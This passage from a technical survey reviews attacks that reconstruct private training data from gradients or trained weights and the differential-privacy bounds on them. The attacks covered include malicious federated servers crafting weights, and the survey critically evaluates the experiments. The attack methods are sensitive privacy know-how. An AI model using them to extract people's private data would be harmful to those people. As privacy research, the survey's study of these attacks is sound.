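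ReLU narrows down the possible choices of $Q$ because an entry in $\Delta$ is zero whenever the corresponding input makes a neuron's sum negative. The true $\Delta$ therefore has many zeros, and a wrong choice of $Q$ almost always removes them. SPEAR (Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) searches for the $Q$ that restores them. It relies on the network's structure and needs no knowledge of what the inputs look like. According to Diana and colleagues, it can verify its results with high probability, and this line of work now handles batches of up to 200. The batch must be smaller than the number of values in each input. Images easily meet this condition because they have thousands of values, but tables with a few dozen columns rarely do.

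### Text and the vocabulary

Text is further constrained because a language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a fixed list of numbers from its vocabulary. The input to the first layer can therefore be only one of a finite number of lists, whereas an image patch can vary continuously. Badiya and colleagues name DAGER (2024), LAMP and GRAB as attacks that use the vocabulary to filter out impossible tokens.

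Such a filter can work because $G = \Delta X$, so every row of $G$ is a linear combination of the private inputs. Suppose each token is represented by three numbers and the private text contains two tokens, $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. Every combination of them lies in the plane $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$. Once the attacker has found this plane from $G$, they can test the whole vocabulary against it. Both private tokens pass, while $(1, 1, 0)$ fails because 0 is not 2. If the model adds positional embeddings, the attacker tests each token at each position. The test is useful only if the text has fewer tokens than the number of values representing each token, because otherwise the combinations may fill the whole space and every token passes. Under LoRA, as Badiya and colleagues note, DAGER requires the number of tokens to be no greater than the rank of the added matrices.

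The vocabulary is like a list of candidates that includes the target, the strongest prior in the earlier ranking, but it lists tokens rather than whole texts. It comes with the model, so the server doesn't need to know what participants write about. A random password passes the test as easily as a common phrase. LAMP also uses a language model to judge which word sequences are likely, which would help to recover ordinary sentences but could steer the search away from a password.

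### Tables and the problem of checking a record

With tabular data, the attacker may be unable to tell a correct reconstruction from a wrong one. A blurred face looks wrong, but a record of a 43-year-old clerk who works 38 hours a week looks plausible whether or not the person exists.

Guessing also scores surprisingly well on such data. Suppose a record has four yes-or-no fields whose more common answers apply to 90%, 85%, 70% and 55% of people. An attacker who draws random answers in these proportions matches a field with probability

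$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which averages 66% over the four fields. Always giving the more common answer gets 75% right. Both attackers know only the marginal frequencies and have no gradient. A gradient attack that recovers 80% of the fields would therefore gain only five points over the better guesser.

TabLeak, which Vero and colleagues published in 2023, checks its reconstructions by repeating the search. As Diana and colleagues describe it, the attacker runs the same search ten to thirty times, measures how much the results differ in each field, and treats the quarter of the fields that vary least as reliable. Agreement across runs suggests that the gradient determines a field, but doesn't prove it, since every run could make the same mistake.

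Diana and colleagues' attack, VGIA, provides a certificate instead. It requires a malicious server that chooses the weights it sends to participants. The server gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each neuron responds only to records beyond its own threshold. For example, suppose the inputs are again $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$, and two neurons depend only on the first value. Neuron A responds when that value exceeds 0.1, so both inputs contribute, and its weight and bias gradients are $(0.4, 0.6)$ and 1. Neuron B responds when the value exceeds 0.4, so only the second input contributes, and its gradients are $(0.3, 0.2)$ and 0.5. Subtracting B's gradients from A's leaves $(0.1, 0.4)$ and 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives exactly $(0.2, 0.8)$. This assumes that an input has the same error signal at both neurons, which the server can arrange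 through the weights it chooses.

The server still has to determine whether one record or several lie between two thresholds. An earlier attack by the same group kept halving the gaps until they reached a preset width, and it returned false records when two true ones lay closer than that. It still recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet pictures from a single batch over ten rounds. VGIA adds an algebraic test that certifies when a gap holds exactly one record, and then stops dividing that gap. In an illustration with three records, this reduced the rounds from six to four. The attacker uses no public data and knows only the range of each field. Diana and colleagues report recovering whole records exactly from large batches, including the value the model was learning to predict.

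The attack assumes that each participant computes one gradient on all of its data and uses the server's weights without checking them. A participant who checked might notice many neurons with identical weights, and Valadi and colleagues cite work showing that participants can detect this kind of manipulation.

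## Reconstructing training data from a model's weights

An attacker without access to gradients may still obtain a trained network's weights. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered recognisable training images from such weights without a generator or any public data. They describe the attack as needing no additional information about the data. However, it used the range of valid pixel values, and researchers have since debated how much the reconstruction depends on this weak prior.

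### Training images as the solution of an equation

The target models are binary classifiers, which return a single number $\Phi(\theta; x)$, positive for one class and negative for the other. The correct label $y$ is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, so $y\,\Phi(\theta; x)$ is positive whenever the classifier is right. The margin is the smallest value of this product over the training data.

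Many settings of the weights classify the training data correctly. Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, proved that training favours particular ones. As training continues, the weights approach, up to their overall scale, a stationary point of a "maximum-margin" problem, which asks for the smallest weights with a margin of at least 1. At such a point,

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

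where $\nabla_\theta\Phi$ is the gradient of the output instead of the loss. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero for every example beyond the margin. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients at the training examples that lie exactly on the margin, and the attack can recover only those. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and a ReLU network in which doubling all the weights multiplies every output by the same factor.

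For a neuron in the first layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the equation becomes

$$w = \sum_i c_i\, x_i, \qquad b = \sum_i c_i$$

where $c_i$ combines $\lambda_i$, the label and the neuron's effect on the output. As with gradients, $w/b$ returns an example exactly if no other example on the margin activates the neuron, and otherwise a mixture. In Haim and colleagues' image classifiers, the weights of no more than three or four of the 1,000 first-layer neurons resembled a training image.

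The attack therefore uses all the weights together. It starts from random candidate images and multipliers and adjusts both to minimise

$$\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)\Big\rVert^2 + 5\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(-\lambda_i, 0) + L_{\text{prior}}$$

The first term measures how poorly the candidates account for the weights, and the second penalises negative multipliers. The prior term averages $\max(z-1,0)+\max(-z-1,0)$ over all pixels, where $z$ is the pixel value. A pixel adds nothing to this term when $z$ is between −1 and 1. Values could be negative because Haim and colleagues had subtracted the average training image. They also used knowledge of the range in the starting noise, tuning its typical size along with other settings over 100 runs.

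Haim and colleagues trained networks with three fully connected layers on 500 images each, to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and odd from even digits in MNIST. The attack recovered dozens of training images from each network, slightly noisy but clearly specific images rather than generic examples of a class. The researchers chose the best matches from about 100,000 candidates, 1,000 per run, by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker could not do.

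The reconstructed images came from the weights. An attacker who knows only the range of pixel values can produce only noise, so the prior-only baseline is close to zero. Why the search found real images was an open question. The CIFAR network's weights give about 4.1 million equations, and the pixel values of its training images are about 1.5 million unknowns. Haim and colleagues pointed out that having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. In a test with 20 points on a circle, they left out the prior term and still recovered all 20, up to some noise.

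### Merging and splitting

In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that the solution is not unique. They removed the prior term, which represents the attacker's own knowledge, to find out what can be learned from the equation alone.

We can picture the inputs to a two-layer network as points on a sheet of paper. Each neuron has a straight line across the sheet and is active only on one side of it. These lines divide the sheet into cells, and all points in a cell activate the same neurons. The gradient at a point $x$ is $Ax + c$, where $A$ and $c$ are constant within a cell. For points with the same label in one cell, the equation therefore depends only on the sum of their multipliers and their average position weighted by those multipliers.

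Suppose two such points lie at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, with multipliers 1 and 3. The merge lemma replaces them with a single point at $(3,0)$ with multiplier 4, and the equation holds as well as before. If the points were photographs, the new one would be a blend of both. The split lemma does the reverse. It can replace the point at $(3,0)$ with points at $(3,3)$ and $(3,-1)$, with multipliers 1 and 3, because their weighted average is still $(3,0)$. Both new points must stay in the same cell and keep the same classification.

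The walls of the cell normally limit how far apart the new points can be. Refael and colleagues' main theorem shows that this limit disappears for two-layer networks whose training data do not span the input space, meaning that some direction is at right angles to every training example. Each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, so moving a point in that direction doesn't change any neuron's sum, and the point never crosses a wall. An attacker can split every training point this way and move the new points as far from the true data as they like. The new points also stay on the margin, so knowing the margin's value would not show that they are false. Such a direction always exists when there are fewer training examples than input values. For instance, 500 CIFAR images cannot span a space of 3,072 dimensions.

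In MNIST, some corner pixels are black in nearly every image. If one of them is black in all the training images, an alternative solution could add 1,000 to that pixel in one copy of a digit and subtract 1,000 in another. An attacker who knows the valid pixel range would reject both copies. If black is the lowest valid value, the attacker can rule out even the smallest split of this kind, because one copy would have to be darker than black. This helps explain how a prior as weak as the valid pixel range can exclude so many false solutions.

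Real data often span the space but are very thin in some directions. For that case, and for networks that satisfy the equation only approximately, Refael and colleagues show that each copy can move a distance of at least

$$\min_j \frac{|w_j \cdot x + b_j|}{\varepsilon + \gamma\,|v_j| \sum_i \lambda_i}$$

without leaving its cell. The numerator is the size of neuron $j$'s sum at the original point, $v_j$ is the neuron's output weight, $\gamma$ is how far the data extend in the chosen direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the equation. The room for splitting grows as $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ shrink. Refael and colleagues conclude that networks trained for longer, which have a smaller $\varepsilon$, are less susceptible to the attack.

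Haim and colleagues observed instead that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both findings can be true because the theorem describes which solutions exist, not which one a search reaches from a well-chosen starting point. Refael and colleagues varied the starting points and the data in their experiments, but not the length of training, so the practical evidence on this point favours Haim and colleagues.

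### How the starting point affects the result

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, had already found in experiments that the result depends heavily on where the search starts. They searched for images that would reproduce the known weights when a network was trained on them. They tried this on two CIFAR classifiers, a weighted sum of the pixels and a network with one hidden layer. The table shows what the search returned and the average squared distance between the true weights and the weights those images produced.

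| Starting images | Result | Weighted sum | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| True training images | the training images, or similar ones | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other CIFAR images | the starting images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

For both classifiers, the noise fitted the weights better than the images recovered from the correct start did. The weighted sum could hardly have allowed a better result, since it has 3,073 adjustable numbers and a single CIFAR image has 3,072. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the general rule that perfect reconstruction is impossible if the model depends on the data only through a summary that does not determine the data. But the network with the hidden layer has almost 19 million weights, so having too few weights is not the only problem.

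Runkel and colleagues then tested a later version of Haim and colleagues' attack. When they started it from other CIFAR images, it mostly returned those images, although it recovered one real training image. When they started it from noise of carefully tuned size, it produced the five convincing pictures they show as an example. Four were among the ten reconstructions closest to real training images. The fifth ranked only 51st and resembled its nearest training image much less, but nobody could have identified it as the weaker match without the training data.

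Runkel and colleagues argue that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. If the pictures were photographs of patients, it would be little comfort to the people in the four genuine ones, because an attacker who expects most of the convincing pictures to be genuine can act on all of them and accept a few mistakes. Runkel and colleagues chose the five pictures as an illustration, so four out of five does not measure how often the attack succeeds.

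Refael and colleagues tested how the attack's starting point affects reconstruction, using data whose only regularity was their distance from the origin. They drew 500 points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, trained a two-layer network to classify them by the sign of the first coordinate, and started the attack from candidates on spheres of different radii. The five best reconstructions were much further from the training data when the starting radius was wrong, but all runs ended with an objective between 330 and 332. Prior knowledge of one number, the radius, therefore made the reconstructions much more accurate, and an attacker could hardly use the objective to choose it.

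The test does not show that the wrong solutions were as good as the true one. The objective would be zero at the true data if the network had fully converged, but Refael and colleagues do not report its value there. Every run may have stopped at a poor solution rather than at one of the perfect alternatives that the theorem describes.

In their second experiment, Refael and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR training images, which an attacker expecting normal pixel values would not anticipate. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed vague features of a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely. They conclude that adding a secret constant to the training data effectively reduces the risk.

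They edited the first-layer biases of Haim and colleagues' network so that it gave the same outputs for the shifted images as it had for the originals, rather than training new networks on the shifted images. They argue that this is equivalent to training on shifted data from a shifted starting point, but the edited network does not generally satisfy the attack's equation for the shifted images. Suppose a neuron has learned from a single pixel value of 0.5 and has $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that $w/b$ gives 0.5. For a shift of 0.5, the edited bias is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and $w/b$ gives 0.67 instead of the shifted value, 1. For a shift of 5, it gives −0.33 instead of 5.5. The attack could have failed for this reason even with the right prior, so the experiment is weak evidence for the proposed defence.

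### Learning the domain from the weights

The theorems in *No Prior, No Leakage* are narrower than its title suggests. They cover one attack objective with its prior term removed, and the results about distance apply to two-layer networks. Merging and splitting preserve the weighted average of the points in each cell, so the lemmas do not show that these averages are private. If a cell contains only one training image, the average is that image.

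Refael and colleagues concede that an attacker might learn the data's domain from the model, but they leave the question open. Their equations suggest a way to try. Each first-layer neuron's weights are a sum of training examples, so they lie in the space those examples span. An attacker could compute that space and reject every candidate outside it, which would exclude the distant solutions in the main theorem. This assumes that the real data have no hidden parts that cancel out, but it requires no knowledge of what the data show.

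A secret constant would probably leave traces too. In a network actually trained on shifted images, $w/b$ is a combination of those images with coefficients that add up to one, so it contains the full shift. With a shift of 5, the values of $w/b$ across many neurons would tend to centre far above the normal range, and an attacker could estimate the constant from them. This would work only if the network had trainable first-layer biases and had come close enough to satisfying the equation.

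*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) proposes an attack that exploits low-dimensional structure in the data, the same property that produces the false solutions in Refael and colleagues' theorem. In its tests with 100 data points, reconstructions improved as the networks became wider. The paper still calls it an open question when reconstruction is theoretically possible.

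### Attacks with guarantees

In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) looked instead for conditions under which an attack must succeed. In a later revision, they note that *No Prior, No Leakage*, which two of them also worked on, offers no provable defence and does not rule out that an attacker could extract the necessary prior from the model.

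Their reconstruction guarantee covers two-layer networks whose input is a single number. Such a network's graph is made of straight pieces, and training points tend to lie where it crosses the margin. Two neighbouring pieces that are not flat at the margin cross it at most four times, and at least one of those crossings must be a training point. If pieces are flat at the margin, a similar argument limits the candidates to the ends of those pieces. The attacker can therefore make a finite list of candidates, at least a quarter of which are real training points, however large the training set or the network.

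The attacker needs no prior about the data but must know the margin. The guarantee also requires that the weights satisfy the maximum-margin equation, that no small change to them gives a better solution, and that one neuron is active on every training point. It does not conflict with Refael and colleagues' main theorem, which applies only when the training data do not span their space, because a single nonzero number spans a one-dimensional space. The 20 points on a circle also span their plane, so the theorem does not apply to Haim and colleagues' test, which succeeded without a prior term.

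For inputs with many dimensions, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove only that an attacker can recognise a training example. If the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, as random points in high dimensions usually are, all training examples lie exactly on the margin with high probability. A new example from the same distribution gives a much smaller output, so an attacker with black-box access can test a candidate but must already have it.

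The proof suggests that 20 training points would require at least about 400 dimensions. But in experiments with simulated data, about 80% of new points fell below the margin at 20 dimensions, and nearly all did at 100.

### Networks adapted with ten to forty images

Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, gave the attacker a much stronger prior. Developers often take a network trained on a large public dataset, freeze most of it and train only new final layers on a few images of their own. The attacker, who wants those images, knows the final weights, the training procedure, the number of private images and the distribution they came from, but not any of the images or the random starting weights. Earlier attacks of this type assumed the attacker knew every training record except one.

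The attacker repeats the developer's training with public data. They draw a small set of images, train the final layers on it, record the resulting weights, and do this 2.56 million times. They then train a reconstructor network to turn a set of weights into an image close to one of the images those weights were trained on. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the reconstructor also takes a class as input and returns one image per class.

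Much of the detail in the reconstructed images comes from the prior. The CIFAR classifier passes 1,280 features to its new layer, which therefore has about 12,800 adjustable numbers, while ten CIFAR images have 30,720 pixel values. The reconstructor has to fill in the missing detail from what it learned about such images in general.

Maciazek and Allison therefore measured how often the attack succeeds by luck. They count a reconstruction as successful if its distance to some training image is below a threshold. The false-positive rate is how often the reconstructor comes that close to a training set when it receives unrelated weights, which makes it a prior-only baseline. An attacker who ignores the weights and always returns the same image succeeds with probability

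$$1 - (1-\kappa)^N$$

where $\kappa$ is the chance that a random image lies within the threshold and $N$ is the number of training images. If $\kappa$ is 5%, this attacker succeeds 40% of the time with ten images and 87% with forty, without learning anything from the model.

The table gives the success rate in per cent when the threshold is strict enough to keep false positives at 1%.

| Private data | 10 training images | 40 training images |
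|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 43.1 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| CelebA | 38.5 | 4.3 |

With ten images, the target model clearly leaks something about individual training examples, but with forty, the gain over the baseline is only three or four percentage points. The CelebA figures may overstate how well the attack would work on new photographs, because the original network was trained on about 200,000 CelebA photographs, nearly the whole collection, probably including the private ones.

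A mismatched prior weakened the attack but did not stop it. With a looser threshold for success, set at the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour in the dataset, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 38.8% of the time, with 6.3% false positives. When the reconstructor had trained only on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, the rates were 17.1% and 4.4%. The gain over the false-positive baseline fell from 32.5 to 12.7 percentage points, so the mismatch removed about three-fifths of what the attacker could extract from the same kind of model.

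Unlike Haim and colleagues' attack, this one does not require the network to approach a maximum-margin solution. It worked about equally well whether the developer had trained the new layer for one pass through the data or for 512. Larger random starting weights made the attack less successful, but weights large enough to stop it also greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

Training with differential privacy could stop the attack, but it also made the classifier much less accurate. Maciazek and Allison considered a model protected if the attack's success rate was at most 1.5% with 1% false positives. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, meeting this standard lowered classifier accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with ten training images and by slightly more than 10 points with forty.

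## Privacy guarantees and what they assume the attacker knows

A failed attack is weak evidence that the private data are safe, because a better attack may succeed. Differential privacy limits every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It does this by limiting how much one record can change the trained model. To turn that limit into a bound on the chance of reconstruction, researchers must assume what the attacker already knows. Their assumptions range from an attacker who has every other training record to one who knows only how many pixels an image has.

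### Clipping and noise

A randomised algorithm $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here the algorithm is the training procedure and the result is the model. Suppose that training without your photograph has a 10% chance of producing a model that an attacker could exploit. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, adding your photograph raises this to at most 27%. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the formula's upper limit is no lower than 100%, so it gives no guarantee about this event. $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, usually less than one divided by the number of records. Patterns shared by many records can remain in the model, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on digits.

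The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the developer shortens any example's gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, adds up the results and then adds random noise to every number:

$$\tilde g = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, C^2\sigma^2 I)$$

Clipping with $C = 1$ scales the gradient $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5, down to $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the noise multiplier $\sigma$ is 1, the noise added to each of these two numbers has a standard deviation of 1 and largely hides them. When thousands of examples contribute to the sum, the same noise hides much less of what they have in common.

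Each training step reveals a little more about the data. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the approximation $\varepsilon \approx q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}/\sigma$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $q$ is the probability that a given example is used in a step.

### From a guarantee to a chance of reconstruction

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, convert the guarantee into a limit on reconstruction. They draw the target record $z$ from the attacker's prior, choose a measure of error $\ell$, and count an attack $R$ as successful if its error is at most $\eta$. A training algorithm then has reconstruction robustness $(\eta, \gamma)$ if every attack on the trained model $\theta$ satisfies

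$$\Pr\big[\ell(z, R(\theta)) \le \eta\big] \le \gamma$$

The number to compare $\gamma$ with is the success of the best fixed guess,

$$\kappa = \max_{z_0} \Pr\big[\ell(z, z_0) \le \eta\big]$$

which is the prior-only baseline. If the attacker considers 256 photographs equally likely and only the exact photograph counts, $\kappa$ is 1/256, or about 0.4%.

For differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, Balle and colleagues prove that $\gamma = \kappa e^{\varepsilon}$. The attacker with 256 candidates therefore succeeds at most 1.1% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 21% at $\varepsilon = 4$. The formula sets no limit above $\varepsilon = 5.5$, but with a million candidates it would set one up to $\varepsilon = 13.8$.

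An attacker who knows very little can fail even at a far larger $\varepsilon$. Suppose they know only that an image is a list of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST digit, with a norm of at most 1, and they want to come within a distance of 0.5. Their best guess then covers only $0.5^{784}$ of the possibilities, and even at $\varepsilon = 100$ the chance of success stays below $10^{-190}$. But real digits occupy a tiny part of this space, and an attacker with a generator knows roughly which part. That attacker has a much higher baseline, so the same $\varepsilon$ protects much less.

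Balle and colleagues also prove a converse. An algorithm must be differentially private if it prevents exact reconstruction by attackers who have narrowed the record down to two candidates, whichever two they are. A developer can therefore use a guarantee weaker than differential privacy only by assuming that the attacker knows less.

### An attacker who has every other record

Balle and colleagues' informed attacker knows every training record except the target, as well as the training algorithm and the final weights. Differential privacy implicitly allows for such an attacker because its guarantee must hold for any dataset.

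For simple models, this much knowledge makes a prior unnecessary. If the average age of three people is 40 and the attacker knows that two of them are 30 and 40, the third must be 50. Something similar works for linear and logistic regression. At the training optimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, apart from a known penalty term. The attacker can therefore calculate the target's gradient from the others and use a short formula to convert it into the record. The attack works equally well whether or not the model overfits.

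Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a reconstructor network. Their attacker trains thousands of copies of the target model, each on the known records plus one public image, and the reconstructor learns to recover that image. Maciazek and Allison later adapted this method for an attacker who doesn't have the other records.

The table compares the average squared error per pixel with the distance from the target to the most similar image the attacker already has. This threshold is demanding because an attacker could not pick out that image without seeing the target. A reconstruction with a smaller error must therefore contain information from the model.

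| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the attacker has | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Attack on the weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack on the model's outputs only | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack without the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The quality of the public images mattered little. Replacing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 made almost no difference, whereas the same change reduced the gain over the baseline by about three-fifths for Maciazek and Allison's attacker. An attacker who knows all the other records probably needs much less information from the prior.

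By contrast, the attack failed when the attacker did not know the model's random initial weights. Balle and colleagues tried to compensate by training five million copies of the MNIST model, with 500 different starting points for each of 10,000 images, but the error did not fall. But developers who fine-tune a published network disclose their initial weights, at least for the layers they reuse.

On MNIST, differential privacy stopped this attack at values of $\varepsilon$ so large that the classifier lost almost no accuracy. At stricter settings, the reconstructor still produced realistic digits because it had learned what digits look like, but they were completely wrong, since the weights no longer indicated which digit to draw.

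### An attacker with a list of candidates

Hayes and colleagues kept the informed attacker and added two advantages. This attacker sees the noisy gradient from every training step and has a list of equally likely candidates that includes the target. The attack subtracts the gradients of the known records and gives each candidate $z_i$ the score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\langle \text{clip}_C(\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, z_i)),\; \bar g_t \big\rangle$$

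where $\ell$ is now the training loss and $\bar g_t$ is what remains of the gradient at step $t$. The score is high if the candidate's own gradient points the same way as the remainder. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest score.

If the gradients have length $C$ and those of different candidates are at right angles, the right candidate's score is on average $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ standard deviations above the others. The same quantity appears in Hayes and colleagues' upper limit for all attacks, which for $q = 1$ works out to

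$$\gamma = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. The table gives the resulting limits in per cent.

| Candidates | Baseline | $\sqrt{T}/\sigma = 1$ | $\sqrt{T}/\sigma = 3$ | $\sqrt{T}/\sigma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 84 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 10 | 10 | 39 | 96 | over 99 |
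| 256 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 63 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 24 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | under 0.01 | 4 | 60 |

Hayes and colleagues tested the limit on CIFAR-10 with ten candidates, training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The attack came very close to the limit at $\varepsilon = 1$, 10 and 100, so on such models the limit barely overstates what this attacker can do. On MNIST, the gap between the attack and the limit widened when a long candidate list was combined with a large $\varepsilon$.

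Without the list, the attacker succeeded only under a much weaker privacy guarantee. A gradient-matching attack whose only prior was the valid pixel range began to work on MNIST between $\varepsilon = 100$ and 1,000, and on CIFAR-10 between 1,000 and 10,000. Both attacks had the same gradients and other records, so the difference came from the prior and how the attack used it.

The experiments also showed that the risk of reconstruction depends on more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 4 and a baseline of 10%, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time (upper limit 20%) when each example had a 1% chance of being used in a step, and about 32% of the time (upper limit 35%) when nearly every example was used in every step.

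### An attacker who knows nothing about the data

Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, object that someone who already has the target photograph has no reason to reconstruct it. Their attacker has no candidates and knows only how many numbers a record contains, but controls the design of the model and the loss. The attacker replaces the network with a single weighted sum of the pixels and uses it as the loss, so the gradient is the image itself. Without noise, the reconstruction is perfect. Under DP-SGD, the attacker receives a darker, noisy copy of the image.

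The attacker returns this copy unchanged, so the expected error is easy to calculate. The average squared error per pixel is at least $C^2\sigma^2$, and the expected correlation with the original is at most $1/\sqrt{1 + N\sigma^2}$ for an image of $N$ numbers. Ziller and colleagues compare these figures with the limit for an attacker who has ten candidates.

| Setting | Limit with ten candidates | Least squared error, no prior | Highest correlation, no prior |
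|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 1$, $C = 1$, 1,000 pixels, one step | 38.9% | 1 | 3.2% |
| Ten steps | 97.0% | 0.1 | 10.0% |
| 100,000 pixels | 38.9% | 1 | 0.3% |
| $C = 0.01$ | 38.9% | 0.0001 | 3.2% |

These minimum errors apply to only one way of using the gradient, and an attacker who knows slightly more can easily beat them. If pixels lie between 0 and 1, guessing a uniform grey square gives a squared error of at most 0.25, which is below the supposed minimum of 1 in the first row. The last row is also misleading, because lowering $C$ reduces the minimum error by a factor of 10,000 but shrinks the signal and the noise together, so a clipped image is no easier to recognise.

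Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not hold for attackers with a prior, and say an attacker could do substantially better with a diffusion model. They expect the truth to lie between the two extremes and recommend reporting both.

### A diffusion model as the attacker's prior

Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, tested that suggestion. Their attacker gets the same noisy copy of the image and removes the noise with a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to clean noisy images, and the gradient here is already a noisy image, so the attacker does not need the gradient steering that Meng and colleagues had to use with ordinary networks.

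The attacker first restores the brightness, which also amplifies the noise. For one CIFAR-10 example with a length of 27.24, $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1/30$ give the restored image noise with a standard deviation of about 0.91 per pixel, nearly the whole range from black to white. The attacker then finds the step of the diffusion process with a matching noise level and runs the remaining steps, using a version that adds no new randomness because this keeps the result closer to the original.

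Schwethelm and colleagues attacked 5,000 test images each from CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet. They report the results by signal-to-noise ratio, $\mu = C/\sigma$, which equals $1/\sigma$ at the usual setting of $C = 1$. Their reconstructions were closer to the originals than the noisy copies produced by Ziller and colleagues' attacker, but not as close as the images picked by an attacker who had 256 candidates and usually chose the right one.

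At a ratio of 5 or below, the reconstructions were no more similar to their targets than two random test images are to each other. This comparison serves as a prior-only baseline, so by this measure the gradient contributed nothing. At a ratio of around 20, the reconstructions began to deviate from the originals but kept broad traits such as gender, colours or object class.

These ratios correspond to very weak formal guarantees. For a single step with $C = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a ratio of 5 gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 33, and a ratio of 20 gives about 284. Developers commonly aim for an $\varepsilon$ below 10. At a ratio of 5, under the formula from Hayes and colleagues, an attacker with 256 candidates can succeed 99% of the time, while the diffusion attack returns pictures of other people. These results are consistent because picking one photograph out of 256 takes only eight bits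 of information.

A ratio of 5 is therefore not a general threshold for safety. Average similarity between images can miss a single sensitive trait, and in one of Schwethelm and colleagues' examples, an observer could infer the person's gender down to a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 1, an attacker choosing between only two possibilities may be right up to 84% of the time.

### Denoising with the wrong prior

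Schwethelm and colleagues then used diffusion models trained on different datasets from the images being reconstructed. A CIFAR-10 model reconstructed images from CIFAR-100, which are very similar but come from other classes. An ImageNet model reconstructed CelebA-HQ faces and greyscale chest X-rays. The larger the mismatch, the weaker the noise had to be for a reconstruction to resemble its target more than a random test image did. With little noise, even the ImageNet model produced reasonable reconstructions of the X-rays.

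The face test is the most informative of the three because Schwethelm and colleagues also attacked the same CelebA-HQ targets with a model trained on faces, although the two diffusion models differed in both design and training data. They had no matching model for X-rays, so some of the difficulty there may come from the X-rays themselves.

They also replaced the diffusion model with two traditional denoising methods, which rely on general regularities of images and are not trained on a particular collection. On CIFAR-10, these did much worse at every noise level. The noisy gradient was the same, so the difference came from the learned prior.

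A real attacker cannot compare the result with the original, so Schwethelm and colleagues propose running a randomised version of the denoising several times and trusting the features that recur. They made five reconstructions of each noisy image, and the average similarity among the five was a good estimate of their similarity to the original. In one example, hair colour stayed the same down to a ratio of 20.

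But they checked this only with diffusion models that matched the private data. A model trained mostly on dark-haired people might give a blonde woman dark hair in all five attempts, and the attacker would believe the hair color was correct.

All of these results depend on the strong assumption that the attacker chooses the model's architecture and loss and sees the gradients. A malicious server in federated learning might do this, but participants could stop it by checking the model or accepting only approved designs. Schwethelm and colleagues present their figures as indicating the most that is currently feasible. The other things the attacker is assumed to know matter less. Estimating the amount of noise from the image reduced success only slightly, and the attacker can find the right brightness by trial and error.

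### When the baseline hides an attack

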